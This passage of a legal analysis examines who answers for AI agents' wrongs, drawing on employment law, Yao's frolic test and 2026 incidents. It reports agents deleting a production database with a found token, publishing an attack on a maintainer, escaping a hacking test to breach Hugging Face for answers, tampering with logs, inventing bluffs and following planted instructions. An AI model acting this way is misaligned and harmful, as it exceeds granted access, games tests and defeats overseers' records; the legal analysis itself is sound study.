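The ABC test's presumption could be useful for AI agents even without the test's three parts. A legislature could make the deployer answer for an AI agent's wrongs unless the deployer proves that someone else should. The main argument for this rule is that the deployer can get the evidence more easily than the person harmed. The refund customer knows that a report went out in the retailer's name, but not whether the cause was the retailer's instructions, an update by the vendor or a mistake by the model. The retailer has the instructions and the settings, and it can ask the vendor for the rest.

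This presumption would decide only who answers for a wrong. Calling a courier an employee does not prove that he drove carelessly, and the customer would likewise still have to show that a careful clerk would not have sent the report. A legislature could reverse that burden too, but this would be a much bigger change, because the retailer would then have to justify every report that someone challenged.

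The retailer may also be able to pass the cost on to the vendor. In a footnote to *Dynamex*, the California Supreme Court pointed out that a large business held responsible for a subcontractor's workers can still recover the money from the subcontractor if their contract allows it. In the refund example, a retailer with such a contract would pay the customer $40,000 and then claim it from the vendor. The two companies can work out which of them caused the mistake more easily than the customer can.

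The European Union has a weaker presumption for people who find work through apps. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put its Platform Work Directive (2024) into national law. The presumption of employment applies only when facts indicate direction and control, and national law largely determines which facts count. The platform then has to prove that the person is not an employee. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that any two of five listed signs of control be enough, but the final directive has no such list.

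The directive covers only people, and its purpose is to improve their working conditions and protect their data. It contains no rule on compensating third parties. It treats software as a tool for controlling workers rather than as a worker, and a platform's use of software to monitor workers or make decisions about them can help show that the platform controls them.

A presumption for AI agents modeled on the European one would help the refund customer less than one modeled on California's. She would first need evidence that the retailer directed the agent, and most of that evidence is in settings she cannot see. But the California presumption also requires someone to identify the deployer. The construction workers in *Mejia* at least knew where they had worked. For an AI agent, the best starting point is probably the name in which it acted. Here that would be the retailer's name, and the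 retailer could then show that the report was a forgery or that another company had sent it.

### Making deployers answer for their usual business

Part B suggests a simple standalone rule that a deployer is liable for an AI agent's wrongs whenever the agent is doing the deployer's usual business. A court could apply this rule without knowing how the model works or how closely anyone supervised it. The retailer could not avoid liability by leaving the agent unsupervised, or increase it by monitoring the agent carefully. The rule also fits the principle that a business should bear the risks of the activities it profits from.

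The new rule would treat a retailer more strictly for using an AI agent than for hiring a contractor. If the retailer hired a call center to handle refunds and a clerk there sent the false report, the retailer would often not be liable, because the call center is a contractor. Under the new rule, it would be liable if an AI agent made the same mistake. This difference is defensible as long as the vendor is not liable for the agent the way a call center is for its clerks. If the law made vendors liable too, the case for the stricter rule would be much weaker.

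The result also depends on how a court describes the business. In the IDEXX case, the majority thought the company's business was testing samples, so the courier's work of transporting them was not part of it. The dissenting judge pointed out that many pizza parlors both make and deliver pizzas, and thought a jury could see IDEXX the same way. Seyfarth's *Mass-Peculiarities* (2025) describes a Massachusetts ruling that selling insurance was outside the usual business of a company that mainly designed insurance products. If that ruling is right, a retailer might argue that its business is choosing and pricing goods, and that everything after the sale is separate. To prevent this, the rule would need a broad reading of "usual business", like the one in the Maine timber case.

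A broad reading works badly for small deployers. Suppose a florist with two employees pays $40 a month for a bookkeeping agent from a vendor with 200,000 customers. The agent credits a bride's payment to the wrong account and reports her to a credit bureau for not paying. She loses a mortgage offer, which costs her $25,000. The florist cannot see or change how the agent matches payments.

Every shop has to keep books, and the agent does it every day, so under the reasoning in *Weiss* a court could find that bookkeeping is part of the florist's usual business. The florist would then owe the bride an amount equal to 52 years of subscription fees for a mistake in the vendor's product. The vendor could cover the same loss by charging each customer 12.5 cents, and only it can fix the problem for all of them. If the florist had sent the accounts to an outside accountant, the florist would generally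 not have been responsible for the accountant's mistake.

A narrow reading would protect the florist, since a flower shop is not in the bookkeeping business. But a national chain could then make the same argument about an AI agent that had replaced its whole accounts department. A court could distinguish the two by how much of the work each business had organized for itself, as the judges did with the investment firm's technology group. That would bring back some of the weighing that the ABC test was supposed to avoid.

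It would be better to keep the broad reading and let deployers rebut it. The florist would not be liable if it proved that it bought a standard product from an independent business, that it had no power over the step that caused the harm, and that the vendor was answerable to the bride instead. The last condition is needed because the bride might otherwise have nobody to claim against. That condition would also require new law, because a vendor is now liable for an AI agent's mistake only if the vendor was careless, the product was defective, or some other specific rule applies. The retailer in the refund example could not use this defense, because it wrote the agent's instructions and could have turned off fraud reports.

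## Deciding whether a harmful act fell within the agent's task

A rule that made the retailer answer for its AI agent would still need a limit. An employer answers only for wrongs within the scope of employment, which covers work done badly but not an employee's private misconduct. If a court treated the refund agent like a clerk, the retailer could accept the role of employer and still argue that the fraud report was not part of the agent's job.

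### Detours and frolics

In an English case of 1834, a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, possibly after going out of his way to see a friend. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". Lawyers still use both words. An employer remains liable for harm done during a detour, meaning a minor departure from the job, but not during a frolic, meaning an independent course of conduct.

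The modern American rule, § 7.07(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, says that employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The 1958 Restatement also required the act to happen roughly within working hours and at the place of work. The newer rule drops this requirement because so many people now work elsewhere, and the change also makes the rule easier to apply to software.

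The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024) quotes at length the official examples, which show how quickly an employee can leave the scope of the job. A junior manager at a fast-food restaurant is handling a customer's complaint when the customer swears, and the manager slams a fist into a stack of trays, one of which injures the customer. The restaurant is liable because handling complaints was the manager's work. If the manager instead follows the customer into the parking lot and assaults him over a personal insult, the restaurant is not liable.

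An act within the scope of employment stays within it even if the employee is careless or ignores the employer's instructions. Otherwise, an employer could avoid liability for crashes by telling its drivers not to crash.

In the Maine case, a McDonald's employee shouted a racial slur at two customers in the parking lot, soon after an argument about a cup of ice. Although he was at work and under his employer's control, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court held that the employer was not liable, because such extreme conduct could not have been meant to serve the restaurant. The court relied partly on the employer's record. The restaurant had trained its staff on a zero-tolerance policy, had received no earlier complaints about the man, and fired him within a week.

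### The English close connection test

English judges ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that it is fair to treat it as done in the course of the job. The House of Lords adopted this test in 2001, in a case about the warden of a school boarding house who sexually abused boys living there. The abuse did not serve his employer's purposes, so an American court applying § 7.07 could easily have found it outside the scope of his employment. The Lords held the employer liable because it had entrusted the boys' care to the warden, and he abused them while he was supposed to be looking after them.

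Motive still matters in England. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a gas station attendant who assaulted a customer, since serving customers was his job. In 2020 it held Morrisons not liable for an internal auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He had access to the data through his work, but he was pursuing a grudge against the company. The claim about the Jehovah's Witness elder also failed at this stage, because the court did not think his crime was closely enough connected with his work as an elder.

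### A worker with no private purposes

The refund agent has no personal motives, such as visiting a friend or pursuing a grudge, so a literal reading of the American rule could produce either of two opposite results. If software intends nothing, it never intends to serve the retailer, and all its harmful acts might fall outside the scope of employment. But none of them would fall outside it if software has no purposes of its own and so can never begin an independent course of conduct.

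The reason for the rule is more helpful. According to an official comment on § 7.07, an employer cannot effectively control misconduct that is separate from the work, and such misconduct may be no more connected to the job than to the rest of the employee's life. The manager who follows a customer into the parking lot might have done the same in a bar. But the refund agent operates only in its job, and it can report people to the payment network only because the retailer connected it and left it running.

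Some American courts also consider control at this stage. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, a 2012 case about an employee's driving on a work trip, the Arizona Supreme Court held that an act falls outside the scope of employment if it does not further the employer's purposes and is not within the employer's control or right of control. A retailer that can stop its AI agent at any moment would have trouble proving that it had no control or right of control over the agent's act.

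### Treating every act as within the task

The simplest solution is to hold deployers liable for whatever their AI agents do while working for them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, has expressed a similar view about enforcement. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. That may be true of the cases he had in mind, but AI agents do sometimes break their instructions.

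*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a narrower rule, based on a 1978 Indian case about a bank employee's fraud. A court would ask whether the act was within the AI agent's configured scope, meaning what its settings allowed it to do. In one example, an AI agent that handles complaints follows a poisoned instruction, pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, and closes a file that should have stayed open. Those acts were within the configured scope even though the instruction was bad.

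This seems right, because a clerk who believes a fraudster's story is still doing the job, only badly. The retailer should likewise be responsible if a real fraudster words a complaint so that the refund agent reports somebody else, because the retailer chose to let the agent read messages from strangers.

But the scope a deployer configures is a poor outer limit for its liability. If an AI agent got around its settings, the deployer would not be liable, even though getting around them may be the most dangerous thing the agent could do. The rule would also reward deployers for restrictions that don't work.

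### Reading purpose from conduct

Courts could instead infer a purpose from what the AI agent did, as they do with people and corporations. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never depended on looking inside a mind, and that a court can treat software's conduct as intentional without making the software a legal person. They propose five factors:

- how far the AI agent chose its own means
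- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain what it did
- how risky the setting was

Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would call purposeful. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web service with a login system despite obstacles such as missing components and denied permissions. It usually tried another method, and sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of AI agents negotiated software licenses 100 times. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints.

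The first result suggests that most harmful acts will be bad ways of pursuing the assigned goal, which would keep them within the task. But 50 trials of one programming job cannot rule out rare exceptions. If the refund agent changed its goal in one case out of 10,000, it would do so about once a month, yet the change would almost certainly not appear in 50 trials.

The five factors are also better suited to showing that an act was no accident than to showing which goal it served. Suppose the payment network rejects the fraud report because a field is blank, and the agent fills in the field and resends the report. This is good evidence that the report was no accident, but it does not show whether the report served the retailer's goal or some other one. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) comes closer to showing this by treating an AI agent's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for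 intent and then tracing the conduct back to the human choices that shaped it.

Gervais and Nay favor a broad rule on scope. If a deployer gives an AI agent a broad system prompt (its standing instructions), everything the agent does to carry out those instructions can fall within the scope of its task. The more discretion the agent has, the more liability the deployer bears. This is nearly the reverse of Yao's comparison between a user and a contractor's client.

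### Treating a substituted goal as a frolic

Yao would end the user's vicarious liability completely in one kind of case, a "computational frolic," in which an AI agent abandons the goal a person set and pursues a new one that nobody approved. The developer would then be strictly liable for a design defect, because it built a system that could depart from the user's plan without checking with the user first.

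Yao's main example is an AI companion that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user clearly shouldn't be liable in that case, since they are the victim. It is much less obvious that a business should escape liability when its AI agent harms a stranger.

Existing law gives a reason to doubt that an AI agent's departure from its instructions should free the deployer from liability. Under the 1958 Restatement, whether an employee's unauthorized act is within the scope of employment depends partly on whether the employer had reason to expect it and whether the employer supplied the means of doing the harm. The Maine court also considered it relevant whether the restaurant could have foreseen the employee's behavior. Businesses now know that AI agents sometimes depart from their instructions, and the retailer supplied the connection to the payment network. If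 a known risk can bring a human employee's unauthorized act within the scope of employment, it is odd for the same kind of departure by an AI agent to free its deployer.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the reasonable counterargument that people cannot perfectly monitor their AI agents, and that holding a person accountable for an agent's harm deters nothing when preventing it would have been impracticable. Suppose the refund agent wrongly reports one honest customer every two months, at a cost of $40,000 each time, and nobody can predict which customer it will be. No extra care by the retailer would have prevented any of these reports.

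Liability would still affect what the retailer does. It would cost an average of $20,000 a month, more than the $15,000 the retailer saves by using the agent, so the retailer would have good reason to switch off fraud reports or go back to clerks. Deterrence is also only one reason for vicarious liability, and the customer has lost her $40,000 whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

Yao's rule would also leave some victims with a weaker claim. The developer is strictly liable only if a court treats the software as a product and finds its design defective. American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service. If the retailer had built the agent itself from a published model, it would escape liability as the agent's user but be liable as its developer.

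A court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable, so the argument for making the developer liable doesn't require freeing the deployer. The retailer should be liable for harm its agent does in pursuit of a changed goal, as long as the agent used powers the retailer gave it. A florist who cannot see or change how a bookkeeping product works has a stronger claim to escape liability, but that claim rests on the florist's lack of power over the product, not on treating the software's act as a frolic.

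### Yao's four questions for the activity log

Whatever follows from a frolic, a court needs some way to recognize one. Yao would use the AI agent's activity log, a timed record of its instructions, its steps and the results. The court would look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls, meaning requests the AI agent sent to other programs, connect that goal to the harmful step in the ordinary way that means serve an end?
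3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared role and the permissions it had?
4. Did the AI agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's normal environment.

The answer to the second question usually determines whether the act was a frolic. If the chain exists, the AI agent used a means toward the assigned goal, even if nobody had authorized that means, and Yao applies the control test. If the chain doesn't exist, the AI agent was on a frolic. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the developer should have built in a request for confirmation, but not, by itself, whether there was a frolic.

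Three versions of the refund example have different answers. In the first, the retailer told the agent to report anyone who asked for three refunds in a month. The customer had received three faulty products, and the agent reported her.

In the second version, the instructions forbid the agent to send a report until the carrier confirms delivery. The carrier's website is down, and the agent sends the report anyway so it can close the case.

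In the third, the agent has paid the refund and closed the case. The customer then posts a harsh review of the store. The agent reports her for fraud, and its log records that it did so to get her to delete the review.

| | Instructed report | Forbidden method | Goal nobody set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person set a goal | Yes, and the step as well | Yes | Yes, but a different goal |
| A chain connects the goal to the report | Yes | Yes | No |
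| Within role and permissions | Yes | Permissions yes, instructions no | Permissions yes, role no |
| High-risk step without confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result for Yao | The retailer controlled the means | Control test, which may free the retailer | Frolic, which frees the retailer |
| Result if a clerk had done it | The retailer answers | The retailer answers | Probably outside § 7.07 if the clerk acted from spite |

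The case of the instructed report is easy. The retailer ordered the act that hurt the customer, so she may not need vicarious liability to claim against the retailer.

The case of the forbidden method is also fairly easy to decide under ordinary employment law, because disobedience doesn't take an act outside the scope of the job. Yao's contractor comparison could free the retailer from liability here, since the retailer neither controlled nor approved the method. The employment rule is better because the retailer wanted the cases closed. Without that rule, a company could also avoid liability just by adding a written prohibition, which takes almost no effort.

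The report about the review is harder to classify. Under § 7.07, a clerk who sent it only out of spite would probably be outside the scope of employment, but one who hoped to protect the store's reputation might be within it. English judges could decide either way. The retailer had entrusted the agent with reporting customers, as the warden had been entrusted with caring for the boys, but this customer's case was already closed.

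The retailer might be liable for a clerk's report even if the clerk was on a frolic (acting for their own purposes rather than the retailer's), because the rule on messages sent with a hirer's apparent authority applies whatever the sender's motive. A court willing to compare software with a clerk when deciding whether the software was on a frolic has little reason to refuse the comparison when applying the apparent authority rule.

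This version also shows a weakness in the second question: the answer depends on how broadly the deployer words the goal. The review is easy to connect to a goal like "look after the store's interests", but nothing connects it to "process refunds". A deployer could therefore reduce its liability by writing a narrow goal while granting broad permissions, which is bad for everyone else. To remove that incentive, a court should treat the powers a deployer grants as evidence of the task, along with its description of the task.

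The first question also needs a small correction, because a stranger who plants an instruction in a complaint is a person who set a goal. The court has to find out whose goal the AI agent was pursuing and, if it was a stranger's, why the agent could not tell.

### Four incidents from 2026

#### The Davos sponsorship

Heyneman's AI agent agreed to a sponsorship, which Yao treats as an unauthorized means toward the goal Heyneman had set, so it was not a frolic. The answer to the third question depends on what the product allowed the agent to promise. On the fourth question, the agent made a large financial commitment without asking.

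The organizers wanted Heyneman to keep a promise, and nobody was suing over an injury, so the rules on a legal agent's authority to make contracts are more relevant than those on scope of employment. Both sets of rules call for similar evidence. Gervais and Nay would ask whether Heyneman's request was broad enough for a legal agent to reasonably believe it could spend the money. A request for a speaking slot or some meetings does not suggest a budget of $31,000.

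#### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. As Brinsa describes it, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. While looking for a way around this, it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it control of PocketOS's cloud storage, and it deleted the volume containing the live database. The backups were lost with it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, and disrupted the business for more than 30 hours.

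The agent deleted the volume while trying to remove an obstacle to a goal PocketOS had set. The deletion was foolish, but it was still an attempt to reach that goal, so it was not a frolic. It resembles the forbidden method in the refund example because PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. The deletion was also irreversible, and nothing required the agent to ask first.

Yao's third question is harder to answer. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. However, the token was in an unrelated file, so the agent's ability to use it doesn't mean anyone had given it that access. Similarly, a clerk who finds the key to a safe in someone else's drawer can open the safe but doesn't have permission to. Yao's question should probably be split into two, one about what the agent was able to do and one about what someone had decided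 to allow.

If a car rental business sued PocketOS over the outage, PocketOS could not plausibly deny that the deletion was connected to the agent's work. The founder blamed "systemic failures" at the companies supplying the AI and cloud services, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But scope of employment concerns harm to outsiders, so a claim by PocketOS against those companies for its own loss would depend on contracts and on the companies' own carelessness.

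#### The article about a software maintainer

In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking him personally. As Yao retells the maintainer's account, the agent's operator had given it minimal instructions and let it find bugs, submit code, reply to comments and write a blog. The operator did not review the article before it appeared.

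This is the best candidate for a frolic among the four. The operator wanted bugs fixed, and attacking a volunteer is an unlikely way to fix them. But the article could also have been a way to pressure him into accepting the code, in which case it still served the assigned task. Yao divides the incident into stages, in which the agent began with an authorized task, drifted from it when it wrote the attack, and then published the article without the confirmation its design should have required.

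In the restaurant manager's case, slamming the trays was part of handling a complaint, but the assault in the parking lot was not. The AI agent stayed within its task when it responded to a rejection by writing on its blog, because the operator had authorized it both to respond to people and to blog. The operator should therefore answer for the article if an employer would answer for the same article written by an employee. Yao's conclusion is less definite, since it makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs.

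#### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the answers to the test, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

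OpenAI had set the goal, and stealing the answers is a familiar way to do well on a test. The intrusion was plainly outside the models' permissions, but on Yao's second question it served the assigned goal. One could object that the models replaced the goal of finding security weaknesses with that of getting a high score. The Decoder describes the aim as stealing solutions instead of solving the assigned tasks. A court could accept either view, depending on how broadly it describes the test.

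If a human tester had committed this crime, its seriousness would weigh against holding the employer liable, because the 1958 Restatement lists seriousness as a factor. That factor makes sense if a crime usually reveals a private motive, but it makes little sense here because the models had no use for the answers outside the test, and OpenAI had chosen to test how well they could attack computer systems.

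Yao's distinction would not change who answers for the harm in this incident, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. It would matter if a customer had been running the same models. The customer could plausibly argue that the software had departed from its task, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had done the task the customer set.

### The records and who holds them

Yao's questions are useful only if somebody kept the evidence. The customer in the refund example has almost none of it.

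| What the court needs to know | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal the agent was pursuing | Dated versions of the instructions, and the messages and files the agent read | Retailer and vendor |
| How the goal led to the report | Every tool call and result, in order, with the model version | Vendor; perhaps the lab, if it hosts the model |
| What the agent was allowed to do | Permissions and settings on the day of the report | Retailer and vendor |
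| Whether anyone confirmed the step | Approval requests, answers, names and times | Retailer or vendor |
| What the agent sent | The report itself | Payment network |

The date of the instructions matters because a retailer can rewrite them in a minute. A log of today's settings is weak evidence about a report from last March. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, advise companies to keep records of the AI agent's configuration when it acted, along with its permissions, approval steps, tests and monitoring. They are lawyers at a commercial firm, and they point out that the same records can help a defendant show that it supervised the agent reasonably.

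Records of what the AI agent did are more reliable than its explanations. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, but a model can give a plausible account of its conduct even when that account is wrong. The stated purpose of the report about the review may be unreliable for the same reason. A court should compare such statements with the order of events, for example by checking whether the agent opened the review before it sent the report.

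The AI agent must also be unable to change the log. After the Hugging Face intrusion, outside investigators found that AI agents had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A deployer that keeps the only copy of the log where its agent can edit it may end up with no usable evidence.

The companies holding the logs are usually the ones that might have to pay, so without a rule on missing records, a deployer's best defense could be to record nothing. Yao proposes that if the company controlling the logging kept incomplete or selective records, a court could assume the missing evidence was unfavorable to that company, or make it prove its case. Gervais and Nay would similarly let courts draw conclusions against defendants that control an AI agent but can't explain what it did.

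Axios reported that Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events from its own systems, so it did not have to depend entirely on OpenAI's records. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not discover that its own models had caused the trouble until a week or more after it began. The refund customer has no systems to search. She may learn about the report only months later, when a payment fails, and by then the retailer or the vendor may have routinely deleted the log. A duty to keep logs would therefore have to last at least until her deadline to sue.

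## Meeting the duties of care that do not depend on classification

The refund customer could avoid the argument about detours and frolics by proving that the retailer itself was careless. A hirer has direct duties of care when it chooses, instructs and supervises whoever does its work, and these can apply to both employees and contractors. These duties suit software fairly well, because a court looks at what people at the company did. American courts take much of the detail from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law on civil wrongs.

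### Choosing an AI agent

Under § 411, a hirer is liable for physical harm to outsiders if it failed to take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) involved a claim of this kind. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' page *Supreme Court rules freight brokers face state negligent hiring claims*, a tractor-trailer hit Shawn Montgomery on an Illinois highway in December 2017, causing permanent injuries that included an amputation. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment because it had picked a trucking company with only a "conditional" federal safety rating.

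Two lower courts held that a federal transport law barred the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and Justice Barrett cited § 411, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026). The case went back to the lower courts, where the broker may still show that it chose carefully. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) notes that Justice Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion, emphasized reasonable vetting as a limit on brokers' liability.

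*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies the same idea to a business that chooses an AI agent. For the retailer, the equivalent of a conditional rating might be a published incident or the vendor's warning against using the product for fraud decisions. If the agent then picks other AI agents to do parts of the job, Gabison and Xian think a claim for careless supervision is more likely than one for careless selection.

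The retailer can also test an AI agent much more thoroughly than a broker can test a truck driver. Suppose it runs the agent on 2,000 closed cases, 40 of which turned out to be fraud. The agent reports 50 customers, of whom 35 are fraudsters and 15 are honest, and misses five frauds. It is right in 99 percent of cases, but a retailer that looked only at overall accuracy would overlook the main danger to outsiders, which is that the agent reports honest people. They made up 30 percent of those it reported, and at 10,000 cases a month it would wrongly report about 75 people each month.

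Even if the agent wrongly reported nobody in a test of 2,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 15 people a month, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The retailer should also run the same case several times. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading AI agents in which those that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. The retailer also has to repeat the test after each major update, because the vendor can replace the underlying model.

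### Giving instructions and permissions

Under § 410, a hirer that carelessly gives a contractor an order is liable for the resulting physical harm as if it had done the act itself. For example, a landowner who tells a tree surgeon to drop a trunk across a public path shares liability if it injures someone. Under § 413, a hirer that should recognize a special danger in the work must also arrange for precautions, in the contract or in some other way.

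The retailer's instruction to report anyone who asks for three refunds in a month is careless by this standard, because a customer may have received three faulty products. A better instruction would list the evidence the AI agent needs before reporting someone, and require it to leave the case for an employee if any is missing.

Instructions are not enough, though. Cheong and colleagues cite studies in which language models missed instructions more often as the number of constraints grew or the conversation got longer. Limits that protect outsiders from serious harm therefore belong in the permissions, where the AI agent cannot bypass them by missing an instruction. The retailer could send the agent's reports to the payment network through an ordinary program that rejects any report lacking either a delivery record from the carrier or an employee's approval. The program would have blocked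 the forbidden report that the agent sent because the carrier's website was down. It would also help against a fraudster who plants instructions in a complaint, as long as it gets the delivery record directly from the carrier.

### Supervising the work the hirer controls

Section 414 requires a hirer that keeps control of any part of a contractor's work to use that control with reasonable care. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Carney v. Union Pacific R.R. Co.* (2016) explains how this duty differs from an employer's liability. Union Pacific sold three abandoned railroad bridges in Chicago to a scrap contractor, which agreed to remove them. Patrick Carney, whose father's company was helping the contractor, sued the railroad after a falling girder severed his legs, but he lost.

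The court held that § 414 makes a hirer liable only for its own negligence. If the hirer has enough control to be an employer, it is instead liable for the workers' negligence under agency law. A hirer with less control can still owe a duty under § 414, for example if it has kept the power to forbid dangerous methods. According to a comment on § 414, which the Illinois Courts reproduce in their notes for jury instructions, a general right to stop the work, inspect it or suggest changes is not enough to create that duty. Esposito, in *A Court's Silence Broken*, reads *Carney* as requiring control over the operative details of the work, not just over safety.

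Courts still apply this limit strictly. ConstructionRisk's *General contractor not responsible for subcontractors site safety* (2026) describes an injured laborer's claim against D.R. Horton, the general contractor. The company had a right to "direct all work" and a detailed safety manual, but the court held that neither gave it control over the details of the work that injured him.

By analogy, the retailer's power to switch the refund agent off would not by itself create a duty to supervise. But the retailer also writes the agent's standing instructions and decides when the agent may accuse someone of fraud. The retailer therefore controls how part of the work is done, and should have to use that control carefully. The florist can do little more than stop using the sealed bookkeeping product, and so would have much less to supervise.

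This gives deployers some reason to keep as little control as possible. The duty to choose carefully partly offsets this incentive, because picking a product with no controls could be careless when the job can seriously harm people.

Gabison and Xian say that the amount of supervision the law requires depends on the context, and warn that language models can make supervision harder because a model may mislead its supervisor or give its supervisor the answers they want to hear. The retailer should therefore check the delivery records and messages behind a report, not just the AI agent's summary of them. Employees don't have to read all 10,000 cases. They can read every fraud report before it goes out, because these reports are few and can do serious harm, and check only a sample of the ordinary refunds. The size of the sample depends on what checking costs and what it prevents.

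### Duties a hirer cannot pass on

For some work, choosing and supervising a contractor carefully is not a defense. Under § 416, a hirer is liable for a contractor's failure to take the special precautions that dangerous work needs, even if the contract required them. A store that has a trench dug across a busy sidewalk, for instance, may be liable for injuries if the contractor leaves it open at night. The rule does not cover ordinary carelessness by the contractor, such as driving badly on the way to the job.

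Under § 7.06 of the newer Restatement of agency law, a hirer with a legal or contractual duty to protect someone remains liable if it delegates the job. In a 1968 California case, a driver was liable for a collision caused by her mechanic's careless repair of her brakes. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court reached a similar result when a school pupil suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, holding that the education authority owed the pupil a duty it could not delegate.

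Van Loo argues that regulators have already taken this idea much further. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to monitor app developers and punish those that broke the rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told banks to monitor their call centers and debt collectors. Regulators can then act against the large company without proving that the outside firm was its legal agent. Having to police its suppliers may also make a company look more like it controls them.

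The contractor rule has therefore weakened quite a lot, but this has helped regulators more than injured people. Carney still lost to the railroad. Live tracking of the couriers did not make IDEXX liable either, although Van Loo would count it as evidence of control. The refund customer could not rely on an order that a regulator had made against another company.

Refund work is also not dangerous in the sense of § 416. Setting insulin doses or operating a crane might be, and a hospital or builder that used an AI agent for such work could be liable for the vendor's carelessness even if it chose the vendor well. But a non-delegable duty is usually still a duty to take care. If the vendor of the dosing agent made no mistake comparable to the mechanic's bad brake repair, a patient harmed by a wrong dose might have no claim.

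### A procedure for the refund agent

The table turns these duties into steps for the retailer, with examples of the evidence that would count against it later.

| Stage | What the retailer does | What failure looks like afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Looks for known incidents; tests the AI agent on closed cases and counts the honest customers it reports; repeats the test after major updates | The test file has a figure for overall accuracy and nothing on false reports |
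| Instructing | Lists the evidence a report needs and what to do if some is missing | The instructions treat three refunds as proof of fraud |
| Setting permissions | Blocks reports that lack a delivery record or an employee's approval | The agent could report people on its own, and nobody had decided that it should |
| Monitoring | Checks the evidence behind every report, a sample of refunds, and all complaints about false accusations | One employee approved 200 reports in an hour |
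| Stopping | Turns off fraud reports after a confirmed false one or an unexplained increase; shuts down the whole agent if it gets around a permission or alters a log | A second customer loses money after the retailer has learned about the first |
| Repairing | Saves the log, withdraws the report, tells the customer and rechecks similar cases | The payment network still lists her as a fraudster a month after she complained |

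The last row can matter as much as the earlier ones, because much of the $40,000 loss may build up before the retailer withdraws the report. A retailer that withdraws it within a day could owe far less.

### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt v. Air Canada

The rules in the Restatement of Torts cover physical harm, and the refund customer lost only money. Section 7.05 of the agency Restatement, on careless selection and supervision of legal agents, refers simply to "harm". But American courts are often reluctant to impose a duty to protect others from purely financial loss. Careless statements are an important exception, and the best-known case about a company's chatbot was decided on that ground.

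In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had used the airline's website to book a flight on the day their grandmother died. According to the chatbot, customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

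Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

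Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had failed to do so. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The airline could not excuse the error by pointing to the correct rule elsewhere on its website, since it could not explain why customers should check one page against another. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

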